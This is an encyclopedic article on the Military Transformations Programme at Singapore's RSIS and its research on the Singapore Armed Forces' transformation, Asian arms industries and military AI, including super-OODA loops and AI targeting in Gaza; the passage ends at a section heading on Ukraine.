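# The Military Transformations Programme at RSIS, Singapore, and its research on defence innovation in Asia

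## The programme's origins and its first case, Singapore's armed forces

The Military Transformations Programme is a small research group in Singapore that studies how armed forces adopt new technology and how it changes them. It is part of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), one of five research centres at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). RSIS belongs to Nanyang Technological University and is both a graduate school and a think tank. The programme's researchers began in 2003 by studying Singapore's armed forces, and later turned to Asian arms industries, artificial intelligence in war and the rules that might govern it.

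### The programme and its host

Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and defence minister, launched IDSS on 30 July 1996. In the *Speech by Dr Tony Tan Keng Yam* (1996), he worried about a stronger China, a Japan that might rethink its alliance with the United States, and a United States that might in time pull back from the region. Bernard Loo, who coordinated the programme in its early years, writes in *IDSS At 25* (2021) that Tan wanted the Ministry of Defence to have another source of geopolitical analysis, one that would ask inconvenient questions. RSIS was founded on 1 January 2007 and took over the teaching. IDSS continued within RSIS as a research centre, and RSIS's *About the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS)* lists ten research programmes there today.

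The programme was first called the "Revolution in Military Affairs programme". The author note to Joshua Ho and Manjeet Pardesi's *Singapore's Security Challenges* (2004) lists both as working on it under that name, and the note to Loo's *U.S. Military Transformation and Implications for Asian Security* (2005) lists him as its coordinator. By January 2009, the note to Ong Weichong's *More than Warfighters* (2009) uses "Military Transformation Programme", so the name changed between mid-2005 and the start of 2009. The most likely reason is that the preferred term had changed, since Loo already favoured "military transformation" in 2005 and mentioned the older phrase only as an alternative. It is unclear how long Loo stayed in charge. Richard Bitzinger, who studied Asian arms industries, ran the programme from 2012 to 2018. Michael Raska, who works on military innovation, succeeded him and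 held the post when RSIS published *How are Singapore's Armed Forces Innovating?* (2019). Manoj Harjani held it by April 2025.

In mid-2026, RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page listed four staff members: research fellows Harjani and Tran Thi Bich, associate research fellow Mei Ching Liu and senior analyst Marine Ourahli. It also listed a visiting fellow who came for a month. The programme has three stated priorities: military innovation, meaning the new capabilities that AI, autonomous systems and quantum technologies may give armed forces by about 2040; military competition and its effect on regional stability; and governance, including arms control, international law and non-binding norms.

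The Singapore Totalisator Board, a state body that passes gambling revenue to public causes, gave IDSS S$10 million when it was founded, and the government matched the sum. Tan said the return on this endowment would help fund research and that the institute hoped to increase the endowment to S$50 million. RSIS also credits private foundations, including the Lee, Ford and Sasakawa foundations. The programme's own page lists no separate funder. RSIS's *A Review of 2025* (2026) describes a board of governors that approves plans and budgets. Tan chairs the board, and the top civil servant in the defence ministry is a member.

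The programme also had a working link to the ministry. According to its institute's newsletter, Ho began a fortnightly electronic bulletin, *Révolutionnaire*, for the ministry's Future Systems Directorate in April 2004 (IDSS, 2004). Three months later, he and Pardesi published a favourable account of the ministry's plans, in which that directorate plays a leading part. This doesn't make the account wrong, and some of the sharpest doubts about the plans came from colleagues at the same institute. But the programme's first case was its main patron's flagship project, and the optimistic side of the debate needs to be read with that in mind.

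### What a revolution in military affairs is

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a deep change in how wars are fought, which happens when armed forces combine new technology with new doctrine and organisation. Francis Domingo, a political scientist in Manila, uses the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich's definition in *The RMA Theory and Small States* (2014). Under that definition, the new technology has to reach a significant number of military systems and alter the character of conflict, so a better tank doesn't qualify. The definition does cover Napoleonic France, which combined mass-produced, standardised weapons with mass conscription, and the navies of the late nineteenth century, which replaced wood and sail with metal hulls and turbines and rewrote their doctrine to match.

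The 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, persuaded many observers that they were watching another one. In the Second World War, as Loo points out, whole squadrons of heavy bombers could not be sure of destroying a target, but by 1991 one aircraft with one guided weapon almost could. In another paper, *New Problems, New Answers?*, Loo sets out the full theory, in which firing the weapon is only the last step. A network of sensors first finds everything important that the enemy has. Computers then combine the sensor reports with data on friendly forces into one picture, which every commander can see in near real time. Whichever ship, aircraft or battery is within range fires. If each step works, the side with the network needs far fewer shots, and a small force might beat a much larger one.

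Barry Desker, then the director of IDSS, explained why this appealed to Singapore in *The SAF's Next Challenge* (2004). Falling birth rates were shrinking the yearly intake of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), but the country had an educated workforce, a knowledge-based economy and a capable defence industry, so technology could make up for the shortage of soldiers. Desker also had reservations. He thought that those who had announced the revolution in 1991 were perhaps premature, and he noted the view that America's adversaries might gain just as much, since much of the technology was sold commercially. He also complained that the literature was written entirely from the American perspective. He argued that a small state needed to study its neighbours' transformations, the operational problems and the limits of the idea, including how officers' attitudes affect it.

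### The argument over the 3G SAF

Singapore's version of the RMA was the "Third Generation" force, or 3G SAF, which the government set out to build in the early 2000s around networks, sensors and precision weapons. Ho and Pardesi argued in July 2004 that the country could build this force on a small budget. Tim Huxley, a British specialist on the SAF, had called the effort "RMA-lite". Ho and Pardesi more or less accepted the label but denied that it meant the effort lacked substance.

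By their figures, Singapore spent US$4–5 billion a year on defence, against about US$400 billion in the United States. It spent US$200–300 million on defence research, against more than US$50 billion. They also put research at 4–5 per cent of Singapore's defence budget, which is slightly inconsistent because it works out at only US$160–250 million. Even if Singapore spent US$300 million, the American lead in research was more than 160 to one, compared with 80 or 100 to one in total spending. Singapore was therefore spending a smaller share of a smaller budget on research, and would have to get much of its technology from others.

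Ho and Pardesi replied by pointing to organisational changes. The ministry had set up the Future Systems Directorate in February 2003 to challenge established military concepts, and allowed it to spend up to 1 per cent of the defence budget on experiments, or at most US$40–50 million a year. In November 2003 the SAF opened a Centre for Military Experimentation with three laboratories, where officers could try out tactics and command arrangements before anyone bought equipment for them. This is a sensible approach for a country that cannot afford many expensive mistakes.

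The centrepiece was a command system called integrated knowledge-based command and control, or IKC2. The services would connect their technical systems and scrap duplicates. They would also reorganise to plan and command together, and cut redundant layers between the person who sees a target and the person who can hit it. Much of the network already existed. Loo describes island-wide fibre-optic and microwave links between air and naval surveillance, for which the ministry had sought proposals as early as 1991. According to Ong, a sergeant in the 3G SAF could call on artillery, attack helicopters, fighter aircraft and ships.

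Ho and Pardesi judged success "highly likely". Their evidence was mostly inputs: an educated workforce, a competent industry, steady funding, and institutions that were at most a year and a half old. They also cited the government's June 2004 announcement that it would cut full-time national service from 30 months to 24, which they read as a sign of confidence in the transformation. That reading may be right, but the government's confidence could have been mistaken, and a shorter term of service also leaves less time to train the people who must run the new systems.

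Adrian Kuah, a defence economist at the same institute, addressed the question of cost that October in *The Economics of Singapore's RMA* (2004). He did not name Ho and Pardesi, but his piece works as a reply to them. His argument starts with advanced technology such as software and sensors, which is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. The firm that sells the most copies can spread its development costs furthest and tends to dominate the market, which favours big American companies over a small country's firms. Research may also fail after billions have been spent on it. Kuah concluded that probably only the United States could afford to develop the RMA's technologies itself.

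Everyone else imports, through joint ventures, licensed production and deals in which the seller passes on some technology with the weapon. This saves money but makes them more dependent on foreigners. Countries keep a defence industrial base (the firms, laboratories and state bodies that make their weapons) largely to avoid that dependence, and an industry that relies on foreign technology does not serve that purpose very well. Loo gives the example of Singapore, which wanted the software source codes of the aircraft it bought so that it could fit weapons of its own choosing. American restrictions on those codes were a constant irritation. Israel was willing to hand over its codes, which partly explains why it sold so well in Singapore.

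Kuah thought the greater difficulties would come from inside the SAF. Replacing old platforms costs money and takes time, people have to learn new equipment and procedures, and fitting the new systems into the existing force disrupts units that are supposed to be ready to fight. Parts of the military hierarchy also resist change. He saw a further risk in the networks. Better-educated soldiers can make more decisions on their own, but the same communications let a distant commander interfere in every one of them. A force could pay for the network and then use its soldiers less well than before. He therefore feared "an incomplete 'RMA-lite'", in which a force bought the systems without changing enough to use them.

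Kuah's argument seems the stronger of the two on organisation, because Ho and Pardesi largely assume that the SAF will change its habits once the plan requires it. It is less decisive on money, because Kuah puts no figure on any of these costs for Singapore and grants that the country did not face a stark choice between defence and civilian spending.

### Loo's doubts

Loo, though he coordinated the RMA programme, was more sceptical than either side of that exchange. His paper, which he finished no earlier than December 2005, calls the RMA "potentially extremely problematic". He agreed with Kuah about hierarchy and found a hint of trouble in the name of IKC2 itself, which still put the stress on command and control. (He warned against reading too much into this, and noted that some SAF officers were already arguing for a flatter organisation, or for brigades in place of divisions.)

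Loo's best point was that conscripts might have too little training to learn networked warfare and keep up with it as the equipment changed. They served two years full-time and then about ten in the reserves, with up to 40 days of training a year. He thought the SAF might split into a "smart" active force and a "dumb" reserve. Ho and Pardesi had offered shorter national service as evidence of success, but on this view it is part of the problem.

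The price of weapons was another problem. Loo cites an estimate by the British analyst David Kirkpatrick that the cost of acquiring combat aircraft rises by about 10 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over seven years. Singapore's air force was about to replace its A-4 and F-5 fleets with an initial 12 F-15SGs. With the government holding defence to 6 per cent of GDP and the economy slowing, Loo saw little room for the budget to grow. The likely result was a force whose equipment improved but shrank in number. Earlier that year, he had made a related point about the Americans, arguing that guerrilla wars consume manpower and that military power still comes from "quality and quantity".

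Loo also asked whether the 3G SAF would suit the missions it would be given. Of 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001, only three were between states. Soldiers were increasingly doing peacekeeping, disaster relief and counter-terrorism, where restraint matters more than firepower. But Singapore keeps its forces mainly to deter, and Ho and Pardesi credit deterrence with making war between Singapore and its neighbours unthinkable. If they are right, the rarity of wars between states is no reason to stop preparing for them. Loo also reports some evidence against his own doubts. After the Indian Ocean tsunami, the SAF sent more than 1,200 people, flew some 250 missions with its ordinary transport aircraft and helicopters, and did well without specialised training. Four years later, Ong was still unsure whether it would do as well further from home or in a mission where some of the locals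 were shooting.

Later events support Kuah's point about dependence. Lim and Li (2024), in *SAF 2040*, count the purchase of eight American F-35As among the most significant announcements of that year's defence plans, and *Pioneer*'s *SAF on Track for Next-Gen Transformation* reports that the crew of the navy's new submarines were on sea trials in Germany. It is much harder to judge whether the 3G SAF was ever "complete". The ministry now speaks of a "Next Generation SAF", and no war has tested the networks. Loo mentions an apparently successful first networked exercise at brigade level, but a peacetime exercise can't show much about how conscripts and commanders would behave under fire.

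### From Singapore to small states in general

Loo's edited volume, *Military Transformation and Strategy* (2009), tried to fill the gap Desker had complained of. Much of it follows Desker's 2004 list, with chapters on biotechnology, operations other than war, officers' attitudes and organisational culture. The chapters most directly useful to small states are Pardesi's on unmanned aircraft for small and medium powers and Paul Mitchell's on whether small navies have a place in networked warfare. Ron Matthews writes on managing the RMA, and Ho on operations planned around their effects. No chapter is devoted to Singapore or to comparing Asian neighbours, the first item on Desker's list. Domingo reports that Loo's introduction gives small states a reason for caution, because the technologies of the RMA were meant for a conventional clash between the great powers of the Cold War, which is not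 the problem most small states have.

Domingo wanted a general explanation of why a small state would seek an RMA, and found the reasons other scholars had given too narrow. Huxley argues that Singapore needs one to deter larger neighbours, but Domingo objects that this works only alongside a powerful ally. Raska's argument about South Korea depends on that country's particular geography. David Betz, writing in Loo's volume, holds that the technology also helps in peacekeeping and policing, but many of the states that do such work can't afford it.

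Domingo himself proposes that the value of an RMA depends on a state's strategy for survival, and he tests this on four countries. Albania relies on international organisations, mainly NATO, and needs modern systems so that its troops can work with its allies'. The Philippines depends on the United States and needs them for much the same reason. Switzerland is neutral and has little use for them. Singapore hedges by keeping on good terms with both China and the United States while maintaining the SAF as insurance in case that fails. The RMA has not influenced Singapore's trade or diplomacy, but Domingo finds the theory's influence on the SAF "extensive".

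Domingo's scheme has only one country for each strategy, so it can't separate the effects of strategy from those of wealth. Singapore had a GDP per head of almost US$52,000 in 2012, and Domingo concedes that very few small states can afford to transform their forces at all. A poor state that hedged would be the most useful comparison, but he doesn't include one. He also doesn't test whether the SAF's transformation worked. He refers readers to a 2000 publication by Singapore's own defence ministry for a detailed account of the transformation, but that publication came out three years before the SAF monograph that set out IKC2.

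## Richard Bitzinger's studies of Asian arms industries

Kuah warned that Singapore would stay dependent on the seller if it imported its technology. Richard Bitzinger saw the same problem across Asia and made it his main subject. He was a senior fellow at RSIS from 2006 to 2021. *Richard Bitzinger*, a profile by the Indian research group ORCA, lists earlier posts at the Central Intelligence Agency, the RAND Corporation, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Affairs and the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu. According to the journal Defence Studies, he died in October 2023. He had been due to co-edit an issue of the journal on the defence industries of small and medium powers.

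### Why Asian states make their own weapons

Technonationalism is the policy of building up national technology and arms production to depend less on foreign suppliers. Bitzinger examined its influence in Asia in *Defense Industries in Asia and the Technonationalist Impulse* (2016) and in his book *Arming Asia* (2017). The policy appeals to governments because they can lose a foreign supplier in a crisis, and even in peacetime the seller may limit what they can do with a weapon, as Singapore found with the source codes of its aircraft. They also hope that an arms industry will bring jobs and technical skills, and a home-built fighter adds to national prestige.

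A country new to arms production can't design a modern fighter from nothing, so to become independent it must first rely more on foreign suppliers. It typically starts by building a foreign weapon under licence, then modifies the design, and later draws up its own, often using foreign equipment for the components that are hardest to make. Bitzinger's conference paper *Military Modernization in the Asia-Pacific* (2009) gives examples of these stages. India was to build six Franco-Spanish Scorpène submarines under licence, and South Korea was building submarines that followed a German design. South Korea's KDX-III destroyer, an example of a later stage, was a Korean ship with a Korean anti-ship missile, but its air-defence radar, fire-control system and air-defence missiles were American.

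Bitzinger thought most countries got stuck at about this point, and he explained why in a short commentary for RSIS, *Asia's Defence Industries* (2010). Most Asian arms firms were "metal-bashers" that made good tanks, guns, ships and aircraft but were weak in command systems, electronic warfare and systems integration, which means getting sensors, computers and weapons from many makers to work together. Few could lead a large team of subcontractors through the design and manufacture of a complex system, as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems do. They also had little money for research. Defence research budgets in the region averaged no more than US$2 billion a year, against US$78 billion in the United States.

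The pursuit of self-reliance made this worse. Governments spent scarce money developing weapons that were already on sale elsewhere, and the results often cost more than the imports without performing any better. Armed forces then bought the local weapons to keep factories open. This seems to me the most useful part of the argument, because it explains dependence partly as a result of the effort to escape it. Money spent on another national tank can't be spent on the sensors and software that the country still has to import.

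### The cost of a small order

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economics. Suppose a new fighter costs $2 billion to develop and then $40 million apiece to build. A country that orders 50 must add $40 million of development cost to each aircraft, so each one costs $80 million. A country that orders 1,000 adds only $2 million and pays $42 million. If the large producer sells its fighter abroad at $50 million, it makes $8 million on each, and the small country could save $30 million per aircraft by buying it. To break even at that price, the small producer would have to build 200 aircraft, so it would need foreign buyers for 150.

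The small country pays a premium of $1.5 billion over the whole order for independence. That might be reasonable if the aircraft made it independent, but if the engine and radar come from abroad, a foreign supplier can still refuse to deliver them.

A very large home order solves the problem, and so do large exports. In the 2010 commentary, Bitzinger recommended a third course, advising Asian countries to consider developing the next generation of weapons with Western firms, "even if that puts them in a decidedly subordinate role". The junior partner gives up some control in return for a share of a much longer production run. *The Defence Industry in the Post-Transformational World* (2008) suggests one difficulty with this. In it, Bitzinger concluded that foreign companies, including Singapore's, would still find it hard to break into the American market, which has the longest production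 runs.

### What he found in each country

China was the possible exception. By Bitzinger's figures, it spent US$3.1 billion on military equipment in 1997 and about US$26 billion in 2010, and perhaps US$6 billion of the 2010 total went to research. That was far more than any other country in the region, and possibly the second-highest in the world. China had also brought some market discipline into its arms firms, given the armed forces more say in design, and drawn on commercial advances in space systems and electronics. Bitzinger judged its newest equipment probably as good as most of what Japan, South Korea, India or Singapore made, though the Chinese forces still had much obsolete equipment. He expected China to face the same obstacle as the others when it moved from building platforms to networks.

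He was harshest about India, which had the largest and most ambitious arms industry in Asia after China's. It had wasted billions of dollars on weapons that missed their requirements, budgets and deadlines. He blamed protected state monopolies and a bloated government research establishment that pressed for Indian solutions whether or not they worked. India is an important case for the theory because it did badly despite having a home market large enough for long production runs, which evidently don't help if the weapon isn't ready.

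After two decades of neglect, Japan was struggling to pay for *kokusanka*, its tradition of making its own arms. Bitzinger worried that South Korea, by contrast, might be a perfect example of "technology overreach", in which early successes tempt a country into projects beyond its means.

In Southeast Asia, Bitzinger saw renewed ambition in Indonesia and Malaysia after mostly disappointing attempts to build arms industries. Both hoped to develop their industries through offsets, deals in which the seller of a weapon agrees to transfer technology or make part of the weapon in the buyer's country. He doubted that offsets would be enough. He thought the two countries would have to either spend far more, perhaps more than they could afford and with no guarantee of success, or settle for a few niches where they could compete.

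### Whether the buyers were transforming

Bitzinger also asked what Asian armed forces were doing with these weapons. In *Come the Revolution* (2005), published the year before he joined RSIS, he wrote that modernisation and transformation "are not the same thing". A force that replaces an old fighter with a better one is modernising, but to transform itself it must carry out an RMA. His 2008 paper adds that this includes reforming how it buys equipment.

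By 2009, Bitzinger placed many Asian forces somewhere between modernisation and transformation. They had gone beyond "mere" modernisation because they were acquiring abilities they had never had. Singapore had bought six second-hand submarines from Sweden, and Malaysia was buying two Scorpènes. Six countries had or would soon have tanker aircraft to refuel fighters in the air. Airborne radar, drones and precision weapons were also spreading. But he said only that these countries increasingly had the "kernel" of what they needed to transform.

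That caution was right, since his evidence is largely a list of purchases. Such a list can show that a navy owns submarines, but not whether the services plan together or whether junior officers may act on information from the network. The comparison with the United States also needs some care, because the American military had not met the standard that Asian forces were falling short of. Bitzinger found in 2008 that the American transformation, despite its revolutionary language, had been a process of "sustaining rather than disruptive" change.

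Bitzinger had two explanations for the buying. The first was rising defence budgets, which grew between 2000 and 2006 by more than 75 per cent in Malaysia and by 68 per cent in Indonesia. The second was a buyer's market. Arms makers in Russia and Western Europe had come to depend on exports, and many of their customers were in Asia. The region took nearly 85 per cent of Russian arms deliveries in 2002–05, worth almost US$13 billion, and 58 per cent of Germany's arms sales agreements in 1998–2005. Sellers offered almost any conventional weapon and added technology transfers to win orders. Bitzinger thought that such deals could shape what Southeast Asian forces bought as much as any threat did. If so, that is another reason to doubt that these forces were transforming, because buying what is on offer makes it harder to follow a plan.

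He also feared that the purchases would feed costly rivalries. South Korea, for example, was building an ocean-going navy to rival those of Japan and China, which could draw money away from defence against North Korea.

### How the claims have held up

The best check on all this is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) data on the trade in major arms. The table gives import figures from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). SIPRI counts licensed production as a transfer, so a country can't lower its import figure just by building foreign designs at home.

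| Country | Share of world arms imports, 2021–25 | Change in volume since 2016–20 | Largest supplier and its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3% | −72% | Russia, 66% |
| South Korea | 1.8% | −54% | United States, 93% |
| Singapore | 1.1% | −27% | Germany, 40% |
| Indonesia | 1.5% | −4.1% | Italy, 40% |
| India | 8.2% | −4.0% | Russia, 40% |
| Japan | 3.9% | +76% | United States, 95% |

South Korea is the clearest case against Bitzinger. His charge of overreach looks wrong there, because the country has found the foreign buyers that a small producer needs. Its arms exports grew by 24 per cent between the two periods, which made it the world's ninth-largest supplier. It supplied 47 per cent of Poland's arms imports, slightly more than the United States did. At the end of 2025 it had foreign orders for 820 tanks and fire-support vehicles and more than 1,100 artillery pieces, more in each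 category than any other of the ten largest suppliers.

These are mostly the "industrial-age" weapons that Bitzinger called prosaic. He was right that Asian factories made them well, but he underestimated how valuable they would become. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the industry's growth to the surge in demand since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some makers of land systems, ammunition and missiles have grown especially fast. Nobody writing in 2010 could be expected to foresee that war. South Korea's success also owes something to the foreign technology it absorbed, so it is stronger evidence against his pessimism about the results of partnership than against partnership itself.

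Bitzinger had picked out China as the country most likely to pull ahead, and on the whole the evidence supports him. China has now dropped out of the ten largest arms importers for the first time since 1991–95, which George and colleagues attribute to its growing production of its own major arms. Bitzinger also worked with Raska and others on China's place in the world arms economy, including its exports. China is the fifth-largest exporter, with 5.6 per cent of the world total, but it has not won a broad market abroad, since 61 per cent of its exports go to Pakistan.

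India still looks much as Bitzinger described it. SIPRI's researchers attribute part of the small fall in its arms imports to better domestic design and production, but they also report substantial delays. India has ordered or plans to order up to 140 French combat aircraft and six German submarines. Indonesia's imports hardly fell, while Southeast Asia's dropped by 30 per cent, which fits his doubts about Indonesia's new arms industry. Japan has changed more. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026), a news report on SIPRI's company figures, puts the arms revenues of Japan's six largest producers at $17.7 billion in 2025, up 23 per cent in a year. Japan's arms industry is no longer neglected, but the country's arms imports have also risen steeply, and nearly all of them come from the United States.

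Bitzinger's broadest forecast in 2010 was that most Asian arms producers would remain secondary or even tertiary players beside the United States and Western Europe, selling mainly to their own armed forces. This has held up well for exports. Most countries outside Asia still buy their weapons elsewhere, and North America and Western Europe supplied 74 per cent of the world's arms exports in 2021–25, up from 62 per cent, while China and South Korea together supplied 8.6 per cent. Asia's share of production is larger. The 23 companies from Asia and Oceania in SIPRI's Top 100 had arms revenues of $146 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the total.

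His view of Russia has held up less well. In *Russian Arms Transfers and Asian Military Modernisation* (2015), he argued that Russian exports to the region were critical both to Russia's arms industry and to Asian armed forces. Russia's total arms exports have since fallen by 64 per cent between the two five-year periods, partly because China buys much less. Russia's share of India's arms imports has dropped from 70 per cent in 2011–15 to 40 per cent. The region now needs Russia much less than it did, although Russia still depends on the region for 76 per cent of its arms exports.

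One of his findings about the American industry is also becoming outdated. In 2008 he reported that commercial information-technology firms had gained little from the Pentagon's enthusiasm for networks and mostly worked as subcontractors to the established arms makers. In 2025, according to Xinhua, two American companies specialising in AI entered the Top 100 for the first time. Their arms revenues rose by 115 and 67 per cent, the two largest increases on the list.

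## Michael Raska's work on military innovation and artificial intelligence

Bitzinger could show that Asian armed forces were buying the equipment for a military transformation, but not that they were carrying one out. Michael Raska, who succeeded him as head of the programme, studies how armed forces use new technology to develop new ways of fighting, and why they usually gain less from it than they hoped.

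Raska has worked or studied in each of the three countries he compares in his main book. His RSIS profile lists fellowships at Yonsei University in Seoul and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and a period as an analyst at Samsung's economic research institute. He earned his doctorate in public policy at the National University of Singapore, in 2012 according to Routledge's *Michael Raska*. Like Ho, he has also worked with the SAF, which he writes about. He has taught at its staff college and contributed research and teaching to the defence ministry and every branch of the SAF.

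Raska's current employer is unclear. His RSIS profile still listed him as an assistant professor in the programme in January 2026, but he was not on the school's staff list in mid-2026. In October he wrote *Caught Between* (2026) for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but the article gives no job title for him and doesn't show that ETH employs him. He also became a non-resident fellow of HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, and advised the expert commission linked to the REAIM summits on military AI.

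### Five waves and then a sixth

Raska's best-known idea is that thinking about the RMA has come in waves. He described five in "Five Waves of RMA Theory" (2011), an article in the SAF's journal *Pointer*, and added another in "The Sixth RMA Wave" (2020), in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The dates below come from his 2022 chapter "The AI Wave in Military Affairs".

| Wave | Period | What happened |
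|---|---|---|
| 1. Military-Technical Revolution | Early 1980s | Soviet theorists argued that new technology would bring a break in the nature of war |
| 2. American adaptation | Early 1990s | American strategists took up the Soviet idea and changed it |
| 3. Technology-loving debate | Mid to late 1990s | Enthusiasts expected information technology to transform war |
| 4. Defence transformation | Early 2000s | Armed forces tried to carry out the idea, and researchers began to test it |
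| 5. Critical reversal | From 2005 | Critics questioned whether anything revolutionary had happened |
| 6. AI wave | From the mid-2010s | AI and autonomous systems revived the expectation of a revolution |

The Soviet theorists were largely writing about American technology. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, traces the idea to the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War and the 1970s Assault Breaker project, which was meant to hit Soviet tanks far behind the front with small guided munitions. Soviet officers were the first to argue that such weapons would change war as a whole. Singapore's 3G SAF belongs to the fourth wave, and Loo's doubts about it date from the start of the fifth.

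The waves are therefore periods in a debate, and the fifth is a period of doubt. This makes the phrase "sixth RMA" a little misleading, because it suggests five earlier revolutions, and Raska doesn't think there were five. He writes that the actual changes followed "a distinctly less than revolutionary or disruptive path". Armed forces mostly fitted digital technology into the aircraft, ships and command systems they already had, and the plans nearly always required more than the available technology, organisations and money could support.

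Raska gives three reasons to expect more of this wave than of the earlier ones, which disappointed. The first is great-power rivalry, which makes AI spread faster. For the first time in decades, the United States faces a competitor, China, that could carry out its own AI-driven RMA. Raska thinks the important question now is whether Chinese or Russian advances could cancel out American ones, rather than whether AI will bring a fundamental break in warfare.

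Raska also notes that commercial firms do much of the development of AI and armed forces adapt the results, a process called "spin-on". In earlier decades, armed forces used some civilian technology, but the large arms companies led the work. He thinks the shift gives advanced smaller states such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel a chance to develop specialised capabilities of their own.

The remaining difference is the role of people. Algorithms may now shape a commander's decisions, and some weapons may choose and attack targets without a human operator. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, because AI can do some of the interpreting that the networks of the 1990s left to people. Rivalry explains why AI would spread quickly, but not why it would change war more deeply than radar or the guided missile did, and commercial development mainly affects who can get the technology.

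Bitzinger was cautiously persuaded. In *4IR* (2021), an RSIS commentary named after the "fourth industrial revolution", he wrote that the earlier RMA had produced only cautious, evolutionary change. He thought AI might finally bring a real revolution, but that its effects would probably take decades to appear. He also thought that countries with weak military research would struggle with spin-on, the adaptation of commercial technology for military use, and that most armed forces were still at the "metal-bashing" stage. They might do better to adopt a few useful technologies, such as armed drones that attack in swarms.

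### Small states and reverse asymmetry

Raska's book *Military Innovation in Small States* (2016) compares Israel, South Korea and Singapore. South Korea, with some 50 million people, is small only relative to its neighbours. The comparison is useful because all three countries are rich, rely on conscripts, buy American weapons and take the risk of war seriously, but have very different experience of war. Israel has fought often. South Korea has prepared for one particular war alongside the United States, which stations forces there. Singapore has never fought a war as an independent state.

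The subtitle, *Creating a Reverse Asymmetry*, refers to how a small state can try to reverse its disadvantage in people, territory and money by building an advantage that a larger opponent can't easily match. In an interview for the Swiss Armed Forces' *Talent is the key to cyber defence*, Raska said that small states could do this through technology and were "no longer dependent on great powers", especially if they became cyber powers themselves. He added that the population must have the will to resist attacks and manipulation.

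Raska found that innovation in all three countries was mostly evolutionary. The pattern varied with how well each country adapted to changes in its surroundings, whether it could find and sustain a few specialised innovations, and its strategic culture, meaning its habits of thought about war. This conclusion is more modest than the subtitle suggests. The comparison avoids the main weakness of Domingo's because all three countries are fairly wealthy, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain the differences between them. But with three cases and three broad factors, it is hard to tell which factor was responsible for the differences.

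The claim about independence is doubtful outside cyber defence. A small state can write much of its own defensive software, but South Korea and Singapore still depend on foreign suppliers for major weapons.

An advantage in technology may also be less secure than it looks. Hamas breached Israel's heavily monitored border with Gaza on 7 October 2023, partly by using cheap drones against the surveillance equipment. Four days later, Raska's RSIS commentary *The Myth of a Technology Shield* drew lessons for Singapore. The attack also shows a drawback of spin-on for small states, because weaker armed groups can adapt commercial technology too.

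### AI in Asian armed forces

AI gradually became Raska's main subject after he took over the programme. In *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, Raska (2020) discussed AI in the context of great-power rivalry. A $61,812 grant in 2021 supported a study of AI in Asian armies, and in 2023 he and Bitzinger published an edited book, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*.

The book compares how different powers expect AI to change their armed forces and the international balance. According to RSIS (2023), it covers the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Russia, and its contributors include specialists in AI, the governance of technology and defence innovation. The comparative approach fits Raska's earlier findings, because if organisation matters as much as he says, two countries could adopt similar software and end up with quite different armed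 forces.

Japan shows how slowly armed forces can adopt AI. The government drew up its first AI technology strategy in March 2017, and its defence guidelines of December 2018 listed AI among the key emerging technologies. Japan also has good reasons to want military AI. Yet Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) judged that its progress in developing and using it had been "modest and incremental". This is some evidence against Raska's claim that AI spreads much faster than earlier military technology, but it supports his view that institutions determine how much AI an armed force can use.

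Raska wrote in *Singapore's Approach to Military Modernization* (2019) that the SAF meant to use AI, data analysis and robotics in most aspects of planning and operations, and that it would have to become more agile as an institution to benefit. He returned to the subject in *Reimagining Defense Innovation* (2024), a chapter in a collection of 25 national studies of defence AI. In 2022 the SAF had created a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, alongside the army, navy and air force. This reorganisation went further than buying equipment, and was the kind of change Kuah had feared the SAF would avoid.

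The other half of Kuah's argument, about dependence, still applies. Raska (2025), in *Rethinking Singapore's Defence Innovation in a Multipolar World*, welcomed the SAF's new units for uncrewed vehicles and its new cyber command, but named export controls and growing technonationalism among the main difficulties. With AI, Singapore's old argument over source codes might recur over chips, models and cloud services, and involve companies as well as governments.

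### The super-OODA loop

Raska's account of what AI would do in battle starts from the OODA loop, a model devised by the American air force officer John Boyd. The model describes combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the last move. Raska uses the term "super-OODA loop" for a cycle that AI speeds up at every step.

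His 2022 chapter explains how this might work in the air. A "combat cloud" is designed much like the network Loo described, but AI lets it handle more data than human staff could read. Image recognition finds possible targets, language software searches intercepted speech and text, and planning software assigns each target to a weapon. Some air forces have also tried AI as a "virtual backseater" that runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation and looks for targets while the pilot flies.

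If a staff needs 20 minutes to find a target in drone footage, the commander needs five to decide whether to strike it, and the artillery needs five to fire, the commander's decision takes up a sixth of the 30-minute cycle. If software finds the target in one minute, the cycle falls to 11 minutes and the decision takes up almost half of it. Any further large saving has to come from the guns or the commander, and an armed force that fears a faster enemy will be tempted to cut the time for judgement.

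In a January 2025 commentary for RSIS, Raska asked whether super-OODA loops would revolutionise military strategy and operations, and in April he wrote a policy note for the REAIM commission on how to reduce their risks. His earlier chapter had identified several. Software may fail when the enemy does something that its training data did not include. An opponent can also mislead it by feeding it false data, a technique known as adversarial machine learning. A faster loop makes both risks worse, because people have less time to notice the mistake. Super-OODA loops also require the services to connect their separate battle-management systems, which many armed forces still find difficult.

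The war in Gaza suggests that the worry about judgement is realistic. Israel has used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to suggest targets. A person still formally makes the decision, but Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) write in *AI*, a critical study of the autonomous weapons industry, that human oversight of such systems often amounts to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. Raska called Israel's use of AI a "double-edged sword" in the title of an April 2024 commentary.

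### Ukraine and the danger of "bolting on" AI

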